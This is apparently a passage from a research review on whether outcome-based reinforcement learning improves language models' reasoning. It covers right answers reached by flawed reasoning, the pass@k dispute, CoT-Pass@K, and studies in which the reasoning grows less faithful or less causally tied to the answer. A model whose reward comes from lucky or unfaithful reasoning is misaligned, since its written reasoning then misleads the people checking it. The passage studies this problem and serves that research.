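The theorem compares whole chains of reasoning, not single steps. In the earlier two-step example, a fully sound chain always succeeds and a faulty one succeeds about 7% of the time, so the condition holds easily. But after a bad first step, training still favours a second mistake over a good step.

It also treats all faulty reasoning as one group. Suppose a quarter of the faulty responses in the last example guess the answer from a pattern in small cases, and this works 95% of the time. For $\beta$ to stay at 0.3, the other faulty responses must succeed 8% of the time. The pattern guess then has a mean advantage of +1.07, compared with +0.97 for sound reasoning. Training would make both more common at first, but it would favour the guess. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases can lead to right answers by coincidence and that training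 may then reinforce those biases.

Answers that are easy to guess also raise $\beta$, which weakens the preference for sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* illustrates the difference with two tasks.

In this 2026 paper, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions. When models had to judge which of two responses people would prefer, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons. Guessing gives the right answer half the time when there are two options, but almost never when the answer is a number.

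Responses can also earn undeserved reward when their errors cancel out. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, give an example from training on image questions. A model asked to count the horses in a photograph missed one, invented another behind a fence, and correctly answered four. The researchers identified 20,600 responses with right answers and faulty reasoning in one pass through their training data, or 8.9% of all responses and roughly 15% of those with right answers. A manual check of 1,000 such responses confirmed errors in 95.8%.

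In the parity problem, the signal can be very weak even when the theorem's condition holds. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the model tries to find the secret positions in a string of random bits that determine the answer. It picks one position at a time and updates a running result. A wrong position still leads to the right final bit half the time.

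With eight bits and three secret positions, if the model chooses at random from eight options at each of four decisions (the three positions and when to stop), only one response in 4,096 is sound. Sound responses always succeed and faulty ones succeed half the time, so $\alpha$ is well above $\beta$, but 99.95% of rewarded responses are faulty. A correct first choice raises the chance of reward only from 50% to about 50.1%, because the model will almost certainly make a wrong choice later. Just reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take about half a million responses with a correct first choice and as many with a wrong one.

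In a simulated parity task with eight bits and three secret positions, Bu and colleagues needed about 1.6 million samples to train a simplified transformer with a reward based on final answers. They needed 76 samples with a reward based on the running result after one position, then after two, and so on. The final-answer reward eventually worked, so the task mainly shows extreme sampling error. In practice, however, a model that needs a million samples per problem may never learn the sound method.

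### The dispute over pass@k

A dispute about pass@k, which allows a model $k$ attempts at each problem, also concerns whether outcome rewards improve reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model led its trained version by about 9% at $k = 128$. The paper concludes that training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. All six algorithms it compared, including PPO, gave similar results.

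A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer at least once by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. Results were similar on programming problems, where luck matters less because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

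Wen and colleagues responded with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet both conditions, the score for a problem is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

On ordinary pass@k, the original Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the original model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the original model could already solve in a few tries, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

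An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked the reasoning in every solution several times. Wen and colleagues scored the solutions under three rules, counting one as sound if any check passed it, if most did, or only if all did. The trained model led on both AIME sets under each rule. The researchers also read some of the DeepSeek model's judgments on the hardest problems and found them fairly reliable, though not infallible.

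Two kinds of judging error would have opposite effects. Suppose the original model reaches a right answer by faulty reasoning in 200 of 1,024 attempts. A judge that wrongly passes just 1% of faulty solutions would approve at least one of them 87% of the time. Such errors tend to hide a gap between the models at large $K$, so they cannot easily explain the gap Wen and colleagues found. A judge that marks down the original model's untidy writing, however, would create a gap where none exists. Having people grade a random sample of solutions from both models, without knowing which model wrote each, would help rule that out.

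The stricter measure also leaves part of the original claim intact. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. By that standard, outcome rewards rarely made new problems solvable. They mostly helped models finish within the token limit and answer correctly more often. Models can improve in these ways with or without better reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether their reasoning improved.

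### Measurements during training

A more direct test is to track the reasoning behind correct answers during training, and two groups that did so got different results. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training of Qwen2.5-32B and graded responses along the way. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start, but slowly, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can do little about such flaws, because a group in which every answer is correct produces no update.

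Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found no such improvement. Before reinforcement learning, 20–40% of correct answers from three models had flawed reasoning, according to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of correct answers stayed at around 30%, as the simple model of a single problem predicts.

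The groups used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The way they averaged may also matter. Wen and colleagues calculated the share of correct answers with sound reasoning for each question, then averaged over questions. A share calculated over all correct answers together can stay flat even as the reasoning on each question improves, because the model also starts to solve harder questions, where its reasoning is worse. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning was most common on questions the model rarely got right.

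*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, using GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind correct answers. The quality of that reasoning did not improve much during training on a group of hard examples that the trained model failed to learn from.

There is also evidence that reasoning gets worse during training with outcome rewards. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a model was trained this way on problems with images, and the rate at which its answers did not match its own reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Adding a process reward model helped little. The drop in well-formed chains that Palandye and colleagues saw after outcome-only training is weaker evidence, because they ran the untrained model in a mode meant to produce answers without written reasoning.

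Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made the broadest comparison before and after training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks. To measure how much its answer depended on its reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far the probability of its answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. They also tested whether the reasoning alone was enough to determine the answer. A second model read the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without, and the reasoning passed if the second model gave the same answer both times.

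Dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Neither property measures whether the steps are correct, but when both scores are low, readers can learn little from the text about how the model found its answer. On tasks with low final scores, a model trained to answer directly was slightly more accurate than one trained to reason first. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason first was more accurate by 18 percentage points.

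The starting point made a large difference. Reasoning that scored well before training tended to score well afterwards. On eight tasks where both scores had ended up near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both scores then rose during reinforcement learning with the same outcome reward, and final accuracy was higher too. This resembles a theoretical result from Barzilai and colleagues, in which a threshold in the model's starting state determines whether the same reward leads to sound or faulty choices.

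None of these results comes from PPO with a critic. In the closest study, *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) trained five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with standard PPO and outcome rewards. GPT-4o classified the reasoning in math responses with correct answers as sound or as flawed in one of three ways: coherent but wrong steps, nonsense, or skipped steps. Its labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 responses. The counts combine responses from all of training, so they do not show whether flawed reasoning became more or less common.

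Shu and colleagues also tested whether PPO does better without such responses. Before each update, they compared each response's gradient with the gradient from a set of human-preferred solutions, and dropped responses whose gradients pointed the opposite way. Among responses with right answers, the dropped ones had flawed reasoning more often than the ones they kept. On GSM8K, this filter raised the share of right answers from 40.3% to 46.1% for the smallest model and from 59.1% to 69.9% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing flawed reasoning may account for only part of the gain, because the filter also removes other unhelpful responses and the human-preferred solutions add information that plain PPO lacks.

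Ding and colleagues changed the reward more directly. In a first trial, they treated right answers with flawed reasoning as wrong. The model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary outcome rewards, but ended up clearly more accurate on the 2024 AIME. They concluded that flawed solutions are useful early in training, when the model can hardly produce any others, and harmful later.

Their full method therefore gives a correct answer a reward of 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if its reasoning is flawed, and gives a wrong answer −1. Suppose a group of eight responses has two that are correct with sound reasoning, two that are correct with flawed reasoning, and four that are wrong. The average reward is −0.25, so the flawed responses still get a positive advantage. Once the group has five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the average is +0.5 and the flawed responses get a negative advantage.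 With this reward, the share of correct answers that had flawed reasoning fell during training, and accuracy rose on both AIME sets and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Every token in a response still received the same advantage, so assigning credit more finely within a response cannot explain the improvement. The improvement came from a second model that Ding and colleagues had trained, using labels from the 32-billion-parameter judge, to look for errors in the reasoning.
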